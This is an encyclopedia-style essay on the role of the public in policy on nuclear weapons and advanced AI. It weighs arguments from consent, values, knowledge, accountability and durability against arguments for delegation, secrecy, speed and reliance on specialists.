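# Public participation in policy on catastrophic risks: nuclear weapons and AI

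## What public participation means and how awareness could reach government

Public participation in policy on catastrophic risks is the part that ordinary people play, as voters, protesters, petitioners or invited advisers, in decisions about dangers that could kill a large share of humanity. Nuclear war has been such a danger since the middle of the twentieth century. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer and more disputed one. Some researchers fear that developers could lose control of systems more capable than people, while others think this fear is overblown. The two are listed together because either could do harm worldwide, including to people who had no say in the decisions that led to it. Recchia and Belfield, two Cambridge researchers, group AI and nuclear weapons with pandemics and climate tipping points. A 2022 US law on global catastrophic risk led to a study of six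 threats, including AI and nuclear war, by Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) at the research organisation RAND. The dangers also overlap, as the study includes nuclear war among the risks from AI.

Small groups have made most of the policy on nuclear weapons and AI. In the United States, the president alone can order a nuclear strike, military planners draw up the options, and scientists at a few government laboratories design the warheads. The wartime project that built the first bombs was so secret that most members of Congress voted to fund it without knowing its purpose. Companies make the first decisions about AI, choosing what to train and when to release it. Their staff and a few outside organisations test models for dangerous abilities, and regulators have a role where a law gives them one. In September 2026, the White House issued an executive order and an accord with AI companies.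 *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president preferred working with the companies to regulating them. At a follow-up meeting on 3 December, officials and six companies set dates for hiring outside auditors and for reviews by company boards, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

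### Two sizes of disaster

Definitions of "existential risk" vary in breadth. *Title 6* of the U.S. Code, which contains the 2022 law, limits the term to outcomes that would end in human extinction. A common usage also includes a collapse from which humanity never recovers. *Existential Risk*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, adds the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential for a desirable future, which could include surviving forever under a stifling tyranny.

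Global catastrophic risk has a lower threshold than existential risk. The legal definition covers events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* describes a threat to the lives of a large part of humanity, across several continents. A nuclear war that killed a billion people and left the rest to rebuild would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. Someone who finds talk of extinction by AI absurd may still accept that AI could contribute to a very large disaster, so a survey about extinction does not measure how many people believe such a disaster is possible.

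### Invited and uninvited participation

A non-specialist is anyone who takes part without professional expertise in the risk or an official role in managing it. Examples include a retired lawyer who campaigns about nuclear weapons and a nuclear physicist who campaigns about AI.

Invited participation is what an authority or company sets up to hear from the public, such as a consultation, a hearing or a citizens' assembly. For a citizens' assembly, organisers choose people by lot to mirror a population and ask them to hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Uninvited participation is what people organise for themselves, such as protests, petitions and campaigns. On nuclear weapons, the US Department of Energy has invited participation through hearings on the environmental effects of its weapons plants, while the large march for a nuclear freeze in New York in June 1982 was uninvited.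 On AI, the White House invited public comments on its AI Action Plan in early 2025, and the campaign group PauseAI has held uninvited protests outside AI companies' offices.

Organisers who invite the public to take part usually decide what can be discussed as well as who attends. At a hearing on a weapons plant, people can comment on the plant's effects on air and water, but not on whether the country should have the warheads. Wehling (2012), in *From invited to uninvited participation (and back?)*, describes the same pattern in official exercises on science and technology, where organisers let environmental and consumer groups speak for a narrow interest but give them no say over the goals of the research. Wehling adds that exercises with individual citizens tend to recruit people with no prior view and no organisation behind them, who are badly placed to press their conclusions afterwards.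 The 2022 law leaves it entirely to officials whether to invite the public. Its list of those who must help with the national risk assessment has sixteen entries for federal office-holders and a seventeenth for "other stakeholders" whom the officials in charge think appropriate.

Wehling thinks that uninvited groups often achieve more than invited ones. His examples are patients' associations, which drew attention and research to neglected rare diseases, and campaigners who helped to get the health risks of nanotechnology studied. It isn't obvious that this carries over to nuclear weapons and AI, because patients' associations know the everyday course of a disease in a detail that researchers want. Few outsiders have comparable knowledge of a warhead or an unreleased AI model, though the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki plainly knew something that weapons planners did not. Wehling also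 warns against separating invited and uninvited participation too firmly. Governments took up official participation partly in response to mass protests, above all against nuclear energy and genetic engineering in farming, so uninvited groups can win invitations. Some scholars would extend participation beyond policy and democratise the study of existential risk itself.

### From awareness to enforcement

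Governments sometimes act on a danger for reasons unrelated to the public. When the public does make the difference, its influence typically passes through seven stages: awareness, concern, salience, organised pressure, a place on the agenda, a law or budget, and enforcement. Any stage can fail to lead to the next.

Awareness is knowing that a danger exists, or that somebody claims it does, while concern is worrying about it. People may be aware of a danger without being concerned, because they disbelieve the warning or assume that those in charge are dealing with it. Their reaction depends heavily on elite cues, the signals from a party, leader or expert that people use to form an opinion. When experts disagree in public, as they do about AI, people can find a respected expert who supports either alarm or calm.

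Salience is how high people rank an issue against other issues, which is separate from what they want done about it. Good Authority, a site that explains political science to general readers, emphasizes that people have limited time and mental bandwidth, so importance is always relative. An issue can worry many people and still be the top concern of very few. WashU's *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits* presents survey results in which Americans named the single most important problem facing the nation. Inflation was the most frequent answer, yet only 6.1–7.5% gave it. Climate change, immigration, crime and healthcare drew about 1–3% each. Surely more than 3% of Americans worry about crime, but most of those who do named a different problem.

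These rankings are imprecise. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, compared answers about the most important "problem" with answers about the most important "issue" and found them very similar. They concluded that both mostly reflected how bad a problem seemed at the time, and that a good measure of importance was still lacking. If so, a voter could care a great deal about nuclear peace and not mention it in a year when peace looked secure. The standard question also asks about the most important problem "facing this country today", which doesn't suit a danger that is worldwide and mostly in the future. Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans’ Issue Priorities*, tried a new version and found more concern about global warming than the old wording had. A low rank is therefore weak evidence that people don't care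 about a risk, though even people who are very concerned may not act.

People who consider an issue important create organised pressure only if they act on that concern, for example by joining a group, giving money, writing letters, marching or changing their vote, and if they ask for roughly the same thing. The free-rider problem is severe here, because someone who stays at home benefits fully if others prevent a nuclear war. People who rank an issue highly may also disagree about what to do. Of two voters who put AI first, one may want development to slow down and the other may want their country to develop advanced AI before its rivals do.

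An issue must next reach the agenda. *Agenda Building as a Comparative Political Process* (1976) distinguishes the public agenda, the issues that compete for a population's attention, from the formal agenda, the issues that compete for the attention of decision makers. Groups with little access to officials have to get their issue onto the public agenda before it can reach the formal one, and many get no further. The political scientist John Kingdon's "multiple streams" account of policy-making, outlined in Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), offers an explanation. In his account, recognised problems, proposed solutions and political circumstances move through government as independent streams, and a chance for change opens when the three join. A campaign may persuade everyone that a problem is real and still stall because it has no workable proposal or the wrong party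 is in power.

Attention from officials does not guarantee a law or a budget either. A government's priorities here are the things it spends money, law-making time or diplomatic effort on, so speeches alone do not make an issue a priority. School shootings in the United States reliably reach the agenda but seldom change policy. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, explain that on bitterly contested issues each side repeatedly promotes its own version of the problem. Extreme risks face other obstacles, several of which Recchia and Belfield list. Each risk is individually unlikely, and governments have not learned from a past disaster to guard against it. The danger may be decades away, much further ahead than politicians usually plan. The country that acts pays for prevention now, while the whole world benefits.

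Even a law may change little. As DeLeo and colleagues point out, many laws passed after disasters send more money to existing institutions without closely examining whether existing policy works. The 2022 law on catastrophic risk requires a report to Congress within a year and another every ten years, and officials could meet that requirement without reducing the risks. The White House accord has a similar problem because its wording leaves little to enforce. According to CNA, the companies "will aim to have" a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027.

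A poll that finds wide concern is therefore evidence about the second stage in the chain, but not about any later stage. Pollsters record what individuals say on a particular day. They do not learn from those answers whether the same people would give up another priority for this one, whether any organisation speaks for them, or whether a minister has considered the issue.

### An invented example

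In a hypothetical population of 1,000 adults, 600 are worried about some risk, 60 rank it among their top two issues, and 6 contact a representative about it. A headline could accurately report that six in ten adults are worried, even though nine in ten of those worried adults care more about at least two other issues.

Now suppose an advertising campaign raises the number of worried people to 750 in 1,000 without changing the other numbers. The headline figure improves, but in a district of 75,000 adults with the same proportions, the representative's office still receives about 450 messages, the same as before the campaign. The share of worried people who rank the risk high falls from 10% to 8%.

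If the newly worried behaved like those who were already worried, 15 of the extra 150 would come to rank the risk high, one or two would write, and the district office would get around 560 messages. Campaigners might expect this, but it needs evidence, and worries that only an advertisement could stir up are probably the shallowest. A different campaign could ignore the 600 and persuade six more of the committed 60 to write. That would double the number of messages to about 900 without changing the poll result.

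The larger figure could still matter through the "national mood", which Kingdon includes in his political stream. He meant what elected officials think the public wants, and elected officials read polls. A minister who already hopes to act may persuade colleagues more easily when 750 people in 1,000 are worried than when 600 are, but the result would still depend a good deal on the minister's wish to act.

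### Reaching the agenda without a campaign

One way an issue can reach the top of government without help from campaigners is through a focusing event, a sudden, visible harm or near miss that pushes it onto the political agenda. The term is Kingdon's. The political scientist Thomas Birkland later tightened it, and his definition, which DeLeo and colleagues use, requires, among other things, that policy-makers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time. The wreck of the oil tanker *Exxon Valdez* is a good example, since it broke a long deadlock in Congress over oil spills. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is the obvious nuclear near miss. For existential risks, only a near miss or a smaller accident can be a focusing event, because a full-scale disaster would leave no government to learn from it.

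When officials and voters learn of an alarming event at the same time, the public's influence on policy is hard to measure. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that such events usually change which issues dominate the agenda in their field and can also mobilise interest groups, which then try to widen the issue or contain it. An observer may later see alarm in the polls, then a new campaign, then a new bill, and conclude that each caused the next, even though the event may have caused all three.

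An issue can also reach government through persuasion by insiders. *Agenda Building as a Comparative Political Process* uses the term "inside access" for cases where leaders, or people close to them, place an issue directly on the formal agenda and regard public attention as unnecessary and even undesirable. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible, and the government began to look into it without the public's knowledge. More recent cases are harder to interpret. President Trump announced a federal "Super Intelligence Force" in October 2026, a week after he met the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). The executives may have persuaded him, but he may also have made up his mind before the meeting or been responding to voters.

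Insiders can also create the public concern that later seems to explain their decision. The 1976 article describes leaders who put an issue on the formal agenda first and then take it to the public, because they need support to carry the policy out. Their speeches act as elite cues that raise public concern. If the law follows a year later, a chart of poll results and legislation will make it look as if the public influenced the government, even though the government influenced the public.

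To show that public concern led to a law, a historian needs more evidence than the fact that one followed the other. Private records in which officials admit to fearing voters or protesters would help, as would a comparison between governments that faced the same event and heard the same advice but were under different amounts of public pressure. Clean comparisons are hard to find because only nine states have nuclear weapons and even fewer are home to the leading AI companies.

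## The case for widening participation

Supporters of a larger public role in policy on nuclear weapons and AI make five arguments, about consent, values, knowledge, accountability and durability. One can accept any of these and reject the rest, and they support different kinds of participation. Some support mass politics (elections, campaigns and protest). Others better support citizens' assemblies, or little more than a wider range of experts.

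### Consent

The argument from consent is that people should have a say in whether others expose them to a serious risk of death. Nuclear weapons and, on some views, advanced AI expose everyone to such a risk, so everyone should have a say in whether governments and companies take that risk. *The Right to AI* (2025) applies the wider principle that the public should have input into any decision that affects it, so it also covers ordinary matters such as loans and university admissions.

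Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge to save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The passengers would refuse, but the driver at least asked them. Häggström contrasts him with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was about to release GPT-5 and had asked few or none of the other eight billion people on Earth whether they accepted the risk. GPT-5 came out without a catastrophe, but that doesn't answer the objection, because a driver who makes the jump safely has still risked his passengers' lives.

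Fortune (2026) reported that the computer scientist Stuart Russell called it a "total dereliction of duty" for governments to let companies play Russian roulette with everyone on Earth. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observed that people inside AI labs discuss a 10% chance of doom, a risk almost nobody would tolerate from a plane or a drug. Axios added that such a figure can stand for enormous uncertainty, so it shouldn't be read like a crash statistic.

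The literary scholar Elaine Scarry applies the argument to nuclear weapons in *Thermonuclear Monarchy*, the subject of Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (2014). In her account, the US Constitution limited war by requiring that Congress declare it and that the population be willing to fight it. Soldiers were sometimes unwilling, and about 250,000 deserted from the Confederate army in the Civil War. A president can order a nuclear strike without a vote or an army, and the public does not find out in time to object. Scarry counts nine occasions between the 1950s and the 1970s when presidents considered using nuclear weapons or came close to nuclear war, and says the public knew of only one of them at the time. She wants Congress to impeach any president who goes to war without its declaration, and wants presidents to report each year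 how often they considered a nuclear option.

The Business Standard review *Absolute power* found her argument highly abstract and objected that Congress had long ago given up most of its power over war. If so, abolishing nuclear weapons would not restore the consent she describes. Still, a conventional war takes weeks to prepare and years to fight, so legislators and soldiers have many chances to refuse, whereas they may have none in a nuclear war.

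A more general objection, which Häggström takes from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, is that nobody can obtain the consent of billions of people. If each person has a veto, nothing that affects many people can go ahead, and most technological progress would stop. If they have no veto, some will bear the risk without having agreed to it, and Hansson thinks it wrong to call that informed consent. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that imposing a risk cannot be wrong in itself, because people impose small risks of death on one another all the time by driving to work or passing on the flu.

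Häggström accepts both points and relies instead on collective consent. He wants elections in which AI risk is central to the campaign and voters are well informed about it, and he says there have been none. "Consent" here therefore has to mean representation, or perhaps a veto for a whole community. Swedish municipalities have such a veto over repositories for spent nuclear fuel on their land. It is less settled whether indigenous peoples have one. UN human rights bodies ask states to respect their "free, prior and informed consent", and Haugen (2016), in *The Right to Veto or Emphasising Adequate Decision-Making Processes?*, considers whether this means a veto or only a fair process. Both cases involve a community living near a particular site. The effects of a nuclear war or an AI that escapes control would not be confined to one community or country, and people elsewhere, such as Indonesians,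 have no say in an American election.

The reply to the point about everyday risks is that the size of a risk matters. Häggström would not worry about a one in 10<sup>30</sup> chance of ending civilisation, but a one in a million chance already means 8,000 expected deaths (a millionth of eight billion). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest extinction risk a person would accept in exchange for advanced AI their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2%, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately, because with a 2% risk each time, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

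Technical findings can't settle whether a 2% risk is too high, which is a good reason not to leave the choice to the developers. But requiring consent doesn't automatically favour caution, because people with diseases that AI might help to cure haven't agreed to a delay either. The argument establishes that someone should ask the public, whatever the answer.

The case for widening participation mainly supports mass politics, because voters can authorise a government to act for them and later remove it. It gives weaker support to citizens' assemblies, since people outside an assembly never chose its members. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* quotes Altman's past remark about letting people elect representatives to a governance board, then complains that neither OpenAI nor its rival Anthropic ever asked the public about its chatbots.

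### Values

The argument from values is about who decides what counts as a catastrophe. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp argued that the study of existential risk rests on a moral outlook that most people do not share. Both worked in the field they were criticising, Cremer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

They call this outlook the "techno-utopian approach". It combines three beliefs:

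- **Transhumanism** is the view that it would be valuable to explore ways of living beyond the present human form, for example as enhanced or digital beings with much longer lives.
- **Total utilitarianism** is the view that the right action produces the most well-being in total, regardless of whose it is or when they live. Creating more happy people is therefore a way of doing good.
- **Strong longtermism** is the view that, in at least some situations, people ought to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the far future.

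Someone who holds all three views will think that the worst thing about a catastrophe is the loss of an immense future, rather than the deaths of people now alive. These views also strongly affect how existential risk is defined. Bostrom's typology of existential catastrophes includes any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. By that standard, as Cremer and Kemp point out, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe, and so would extinction in a nuclear war. The philosopher Toby Ord keeps only the looser wording about lost potential, but listing the threats to that potential still requires some idea of what it consists of.

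The choice of values can also outweigh the rest of a calculation. Häggström's one-in-a-million risk means an average loss of 8,000 lives if only living people count. With Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> future people on Earth, the average loss is 10 billion lives, more than the world's present population.

Cremer and Kemp think these values also affect policy. Ord rated AI the largest existential risk of the next hundred years, but recommended research on making advanced AI safe rather than delaying or halting its development. Bostrom has discussed a worldwide surveillance system, in which every citizen would wear cameras, as protection against technologies that could destroy civilisation. Some people would welcome such a system and others would be appalled by it, and Cremer and Kemp object to a small group of scholars making the choice.

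"Democratising Risk" proposes separating questions that existential risk studies now combines. Ethicists would study why extinction would be bad and what kinds of society are worth having. Scientists would study the possible causes and likelihood of a global catastrophe or human extinction, without first agreeing on an ideal future. Researchers would state their moral assumptions openly, and the field would recruit people with different beliefs and backgrounds. Deliberative assemblies would consider policy recommendations, which would also need approval from a wider group of citizens.

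Cremer and Kemp's evidence that the outlook is unrepresentative is rather thin. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% of them men. Neither shows how many ordinary people would agree with transhumanists, and Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that this is unknown. They are still probably right that few people hold all three beliefs at once.

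A bigger difficulty is that people can fear extinction without being techno-utopians. Cremer and Kemp themselves say that many moral theories give reasons to prevent it. Häggström has some sympathy with longtermism but now considers it "an impractical detour", because AI might kill people who are alive today. If he is right, researchers with more ordinary values would still worry about AI and nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp also concede that an unpopular moral view may be correct.

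People who agree that extinction is terrible may still disagree about how much liberty, prosperity or medical progress to give up for a given reduction in the risk. Transhumanists see slowing technology down as a loss, while many others see it as prudent. Citizens' assemblies are well suited to such trade-offs because their members have time to learn what would be given up and to change their minds. Recruiting a wider mix of scholars would also help. This argument gives less support to mass politics, since governments can rarely learn from an election which trade-offs voters would accept.

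### Knowledge

Cremer and Kemp also claim that democratic procedures would produce better judgements. They draw on the political theorist Hélène Landemore. According to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), Landemore holds that a cognitively diverse group that deliberates will outperform individual experts, however capable. Members of such a group approach problems in different ways, and may or may not also differ in age, class or nationality.

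Landemore builds on a mathematical model by Lu Hong and Scott Page. In the model, each person uses their own method to search for the best answer to a problem. One person improves the answer as far as their method allows, and then another takes over. The best individuals tend to have similar methods, so they get stuck in the same places. A mixed group gets stuck only at an answer that none of its members can improve. As a result, a group picked at random can beat a group of the best individuals.

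Cremer and Kemp report this result without the conditions it depends on. The problem must be too hard for any one person to solve reliably. The group must be fairly large and drawn from a large and varied pool. Every member must be reasonably competent, and members must agree which of two answers is better when they see them. For every answer short of the best, someone in the pool must know how to improve it.

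Averaging people's estimates works well only if their errors are not all in the same direction. Suppose a risk is really 10%. If one person says 2% and another says 22%, their average is 12%, which is close. If they say 22% and 30%, the average is 26%, and consulting both has helped very little.

Catastrophic risks fit these conditions badly. Engineers can test two bridge designs and see which is stronger, but nobody can test whether a treaty cut the yearly chance of nuclear war from 1% to 0.5%, so a group may not recognise the better answer even when a member proposes it. The group's competence is also doubtful on technical questions, since a hundred people who know nothing about warhead design won't find a flaw in a warhead by discussing it.

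Defenders of participation can reply that specialists lack feedback on their predictions too. Experts have no track record of predicting nuclear wars or AI takeovers, so their confidence should count for less. Those who trained at the same few universities may well share the same errors. Many remedies also depend on law, institutions and ordinary human behaviour, about which physicists and programmers have no special knowledge.

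This argument most directly supports a more varied body of experts. Lazar, Narayanan and Howard (2023) called for something similar in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, saying that planning for AI needs expertise from several disciplines. The argument may also support citizens' assemblies, where members hear evidence and build on one another's suggestions. It gives little support to mass politics, because most voters never exchange ideas in that way.

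Some democrats would say that the argument for participation doesn't need this claim. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* describes two philosophers who hold this view. Daniel Viehoff argues that knowing more does not give anyone the right to rule, and Thomas Christiano bases democratic authority on treating people as equals in a way they can recognise. Both positions bring the dispute back to something close to consent.

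### Accountability

People who build or fund a technology usually gain if it continues, so even honest ones may underrate its dangers. Somebody without a stake should be able to check their judgment. AI companies are an obvious case. OpenAI's first framework for dangerous capabilities, which Häggström describes, had the company test its own models, define the risk levels and set the rules on what it could release.

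On nuclear weapons, the conflict of interest extends to the analysts whom governments and journalists consult. In *No such thing as a free donation?*, Egeland and Pelopidas (2022) examined the funding of 45 leading foreign policy think tanks and reported that effectively all of the think tanks took money from companies that make or maintain nuclear weapon systems, or from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence. The Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, which ranked first in the world for defence, listed donations of about $1.6 million to $3.6 million from 11 such companies in 2018.

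The headline finding is weaker than it sounds. Of the 45 think tanks, 58% had company money, 91% had government money and 56% had both, so 93%, not all, had money from at least one of these sources. The definition of an interested government is also very broad, covering 39 states, including every member of NATO. A think tank with a grant from the Norwegian foreign ministry therefore counts as taking money from a nuclear vested interest. The 58% share with company money is more informative.

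Egeland and Pelopidas also interviewed nine current or former think tank analysts and four people who managed grants for donors. They describe three ways in which money affects the work:

- **Censorship** is direct interference. It was rare, but one researcher said that a director had cancelled a whole project under pressure from its main funder.
- **Self-censorship** was far more common. All but one or two of the analysts admitted to it, usually by avoiding topics that a donor might dislike. A former grant manager at a foreign ministry said that the ministry's main deterrent was its ability to deny future funding.
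- **Filtering** is the choice of whom to fund in the first place. Egeland and Pelopidas consider it the most important of the three. An analyst who sincerely believes in deterrence need not change a word to keep a job, while one who doubts it may never be hired.

None of this proves that the money changed anyone's conclusions. Critics writing in Responsible Statecraft (2021) admitted that their own research on think tank donors didn't prove it either. Egeland and Pelopidas did not compare the output of think tanks with different funders or choose their interviewees to be representative. They say their evidence supports a plausible hypothesis but does not prove it.

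Filtering partly answers the objection, because it can narrow a debate without changing anyone's mind. In their summary for a general audience, Egeland and Pelopidas worry about the make-up of the whole field, not the honesty of individual analysts. They also cite historical research on NATO administrators who agreed in the 1980s to stall funding for studies of nuclear winter, the severe cooling that might follow a nuclear war. The science was unsettled at the time. The balance of funding may have worsened since. The Wilson Center reports that the Hewlett and MacArthur foundations have left the nuclear field for lack of measurable progress, which gives analysts fewer alternatives to funding from governments and contractors.

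People who warn of catastrophe also have funders. According to Cremer and Kemp, Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by a co-founder of Facebook and his wife, had given $196 million to work on potential risks from AI by the end of 2021. Anyone who discounts a deterrence expert because of a donation from Lockheed Martin should be ready to question an AI safety institute's funding too.

Egeland and Pelopidas recommend modest remedies. They want think tanks to disclose every donor and the size of each gift, research councils to pay for policy work, and university scholars with secure jobs to take a larger part in public debate. Pelopidas had already argued, in *Nuclear Weapons Scholarship as a Case of Self-Censorship in Security Studies*, that nuclear scholars have a special responsibility to the general public. These measures would give the public more independent experts but not a vote.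 Citizens' assemblies could do somewhat more, because members chosen by lot seldom have a financial stake, though they would still depend on the experts the organisers invite.

### Durability

A practical argument for widening participation is that measures against catastrophic risks need public backing to last. Preventing a catastrophe can take decades, while governments change every few years, and a new government can easily undo a policy that few voters care about. For example, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety on his first day in office in January 2025.

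*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes postponing AI that is far more capable than humans, potentially for decades, so the agreement would have to outlive many governments in many countries. It refers to a 2025 public statement that called for a ban until there was broad scientific agreement on safety and "strong public buy-in". The statement makes public buy-in a condition only for lifting the ban, so its supporters could consistently accept a ban that officials had negotiated without any public involvement.

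Nuclear weapons are a difficult case for this argument. Harvard Magazine reports that 73% of Americans say they want all nuclear weapons eliminated, yet the US has kept a nuclear arsenal since 1945. A policy can evidently last for generations against the stated wishes of a majority if those wishes are weak and powerful institutions support the policy.

Armed services, laboratories and contractors argue for nuclear arsenals in every budget. Few organised groups benefit from restraint, so it depends more on voters who would object if it ended. Treaties offer some protection, but governments can leave them, as the United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. Public support does not guarantee restraint either, because opinion can turn against a sound policy as well as a bad one.

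The strongest practical argument for mass politics is that it makes policies more durable. A policy is more likely to survive if the voters who care most about it belong to organisations that will notice when a government tries to drop it. A citizens' assembly, by contrast, usually disbands once it has reported, and its members cannot punish a government that abandons their recommendations.

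## The case for relying on specialists and governments

The oldest rival to democracy is rule by guardians, a small group who know what is good for everyone and are virtuous enough to pursue it. Plato proposed this in the *Republic*, and Confucius held a similar view. The political scientist Robert Dahl (1985), in *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture he gave in Chile, thought that probably no area of policy supported this idea better than nuclear weapons. Few subjects are as complex, and a mistake on any other subject could not harm as many people.

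Hardly anyone now defends guardianship outright. People who favour specialist control usually want specialists to work under an elected government. They think direct participation would add little to the control voters already have and might make a disaster more likely.

### Delegation

Voters lack the time and training to decide how engineers should design a warhead or test an AI model. They elect representatives, who hire specialists. In *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, Sterre van Buuren accepts that this can be democratic, provided citizens can remove their representatives, choose between distinct candidates and get enough information to judge them. Legislatures also renew their consent to nuclear arsenals whenever they pass a defence budget. In the twentieth century, Congress and public opinion limited what American presidents could do with the country's nuclear arsenal.

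In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022) applies similar reasoning to AI. He thinks wider participation would duplicate existing institutions and use resources in ways that lead to injustice. A weekday hearing, for example, favours people who can take the day off. He would rather democratise the government bodies that already make decisions. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* also argues for indirect oversight, because direct participation could be slow, expensive and a heavy burden on participants.

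In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) argue that many plausible objections to democratising AI rest on misconceptions, though they grant that it may have drawbacks. The case for delegation is also weaker for AI than for nuclear weapons, because companies that voters did not choose make most of the decisions about AI.

Van Buuren objects that approving a nuclear arsenal does not mean consenting to any particular use of it. Kennette Benedict, a former publisher of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, adds that most elected representatives have no accepted part in nuclear decisions either. If so, voters have delegated their power over these decisions to representatives who mostly don't exercise it.

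Delegation also depends on voters being able to tell when it fails. A surgeon's patient usually finds out whether the operation worked, but voters can't easily tell whether a year without nuclear war resulted from good policy or luck. They may not recognize a failure until it is too late to vote out the officials responsible.

Dahl himself replied that the hardest nuclear questions are moral ones, such as whether a nuclear war could ever be justified, whether it is right to threaten one, when a country may use the weapons, what it may target, and when it should surrender instead. Knowing how missiles work doesn't answer any of these. He saw no reason to think that the few people who made American nuclear policy had special moral ability, and suspected that their work might even dull the moral ability they had.

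He also gives examples of questions that specialists had neglected. A social scientist at RAND found that surrender was a taboo subject there. The strategist Paul Bracken knew of no study of how to end a nuclear war in Europe, even though attacks on military targets alone had caused 10 to 15 million simulated deaths in a 1962 German war game. By contrast, a 1983 public letter from America's Catholic bishops, who were not weapons specialists, got many citizens thinking about the ethics of nuclear war.

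### Secrecy

Some facts are far more useful to an attacker than to a voter. People can form an opinion about nuclear policy without seeing the blueprint of a warhead or knowing the route of a submarine, so keeping these secret does little harm to democracy.

Secrecy about strategy is harder to judge. Deterrence works by convincing an enemy that an attack would bring retaliation, and van Buuren describes it as a kind of collective bluff. The bishops' letter condemned retaliation against enemy cities even after an attack on American ones. If Congress had publicly debated and adopted that view, Soviet planners would have had less to fear. So a government that relies on deterrence has a reason, and not obviously a bad one, to avoid an honest public debate about what it would do if attacked.

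Dangerous information is a problem with AI too. *Democratising AI* describes a tool that someone could easily repurpose to discover new toxins for chemical weapons, so giving everyone access may not be desirable. It suggests a staged release, in which developers widen access cautiously. But restricting a tool is different from restricting debate about it, since a legislature can discuss whether companies should build such tools without publishing dangerous information.

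Secrecy has also hidden accidents and errors. In January 1961, a US bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. The public knew about the crash but did not learn until 2013 that a government engineer had found that a single switch prevented a catastrophe. Harvard Magazine reports that President Eisenhower authorized some commanders to launch a nuclear strike if he was unavailable, and voters at the time had no chance to object. According to The Loop's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons*, the US government reportedly threatened North Vietnam with an atomic bomb thirteen times when most Americans had turned against the war. Most American voters did not know about such threats, although the North Vietnamese would have.

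The facts about the Goldsboro accident would have been of little use to an enemy, but voters could have used them to demand safer bombs. Van Buuren thinks that far-reaching secrecy comes from particular beliefs about what deterrence requires, and that a nuclear-armed state could choose differently. There is therefore a good case for keeping designs and codes secret, an arguable one for war plans, and a poor one for accidents.

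### Speed

A missile can land within minutes of its detection. If a government wants to retaliate before the attack destroys its weapons or kills its leaders, somebody must be able to decide at once. No parliament could meet in time.

Van Buuren replies that this applies only to retaliation. In 1985 the United States estimated that if the Soviet Union attacked Europe, it would have two or three days to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first, which was enough time for Congress to meet. The public could also debate in advance whether to keep weapons that leave a president only minutes to decide. Van Buuren still concludes that nuclear weapons cannot be under adequate democratic control, because a few people can start a war that nobody can stop. In a 1953 essay quoted in Arms Control Wonk (2016), Dahl wrote that democratic processes did not work effectively for atomic energy policy.

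Decisions about AI take months rather than minutes, but laws can take years. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields might be only one or two years away. He said that regulations often backfire, especially when technology is changing quickly, so he favoured limited, simple rules until there was evidence for stronger ones. The rules would bind his own company, which is a reason for caution about his advice but doesn't make it wrong.

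In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025, Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, argued that useful AI policies keep changing, while popular movements find it hard to change their demands. He thought that a demand to pause at the level of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, would have been basically unworkable by then, as would a demand for rules that apply only to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. An expert can quickly drop an outdated proposal, but members of a movement may see this as betrayal. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because they could count deaths, but people who want to prevent extinction by AI have no similar number to follow.

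This is a good argument against the public campaigning for specific technical thresholds, but it has less force against public debate about goals. A limit on training may be out of date within two years, but people will still have to decide how much risk to accept in exchange for new medicines. A legislature could set the goal and leave a regulator to adjust the threshold. The pace of AI development, unlike the flight time of a missile, also depends partly on what companies and governments choose to do. If development is moving too fast for anyone to govern, the public has good reason to ask whether it should slow down.

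### Neglected causes

Somebody has to study an unfamiliar danger before most people can worry about it. A few philosophers, programmers and rich donors took up the risk of losing control of AI long before it was widely discussed. If a majority of the public had controlled their budgets, it might well have spent the money on something else.

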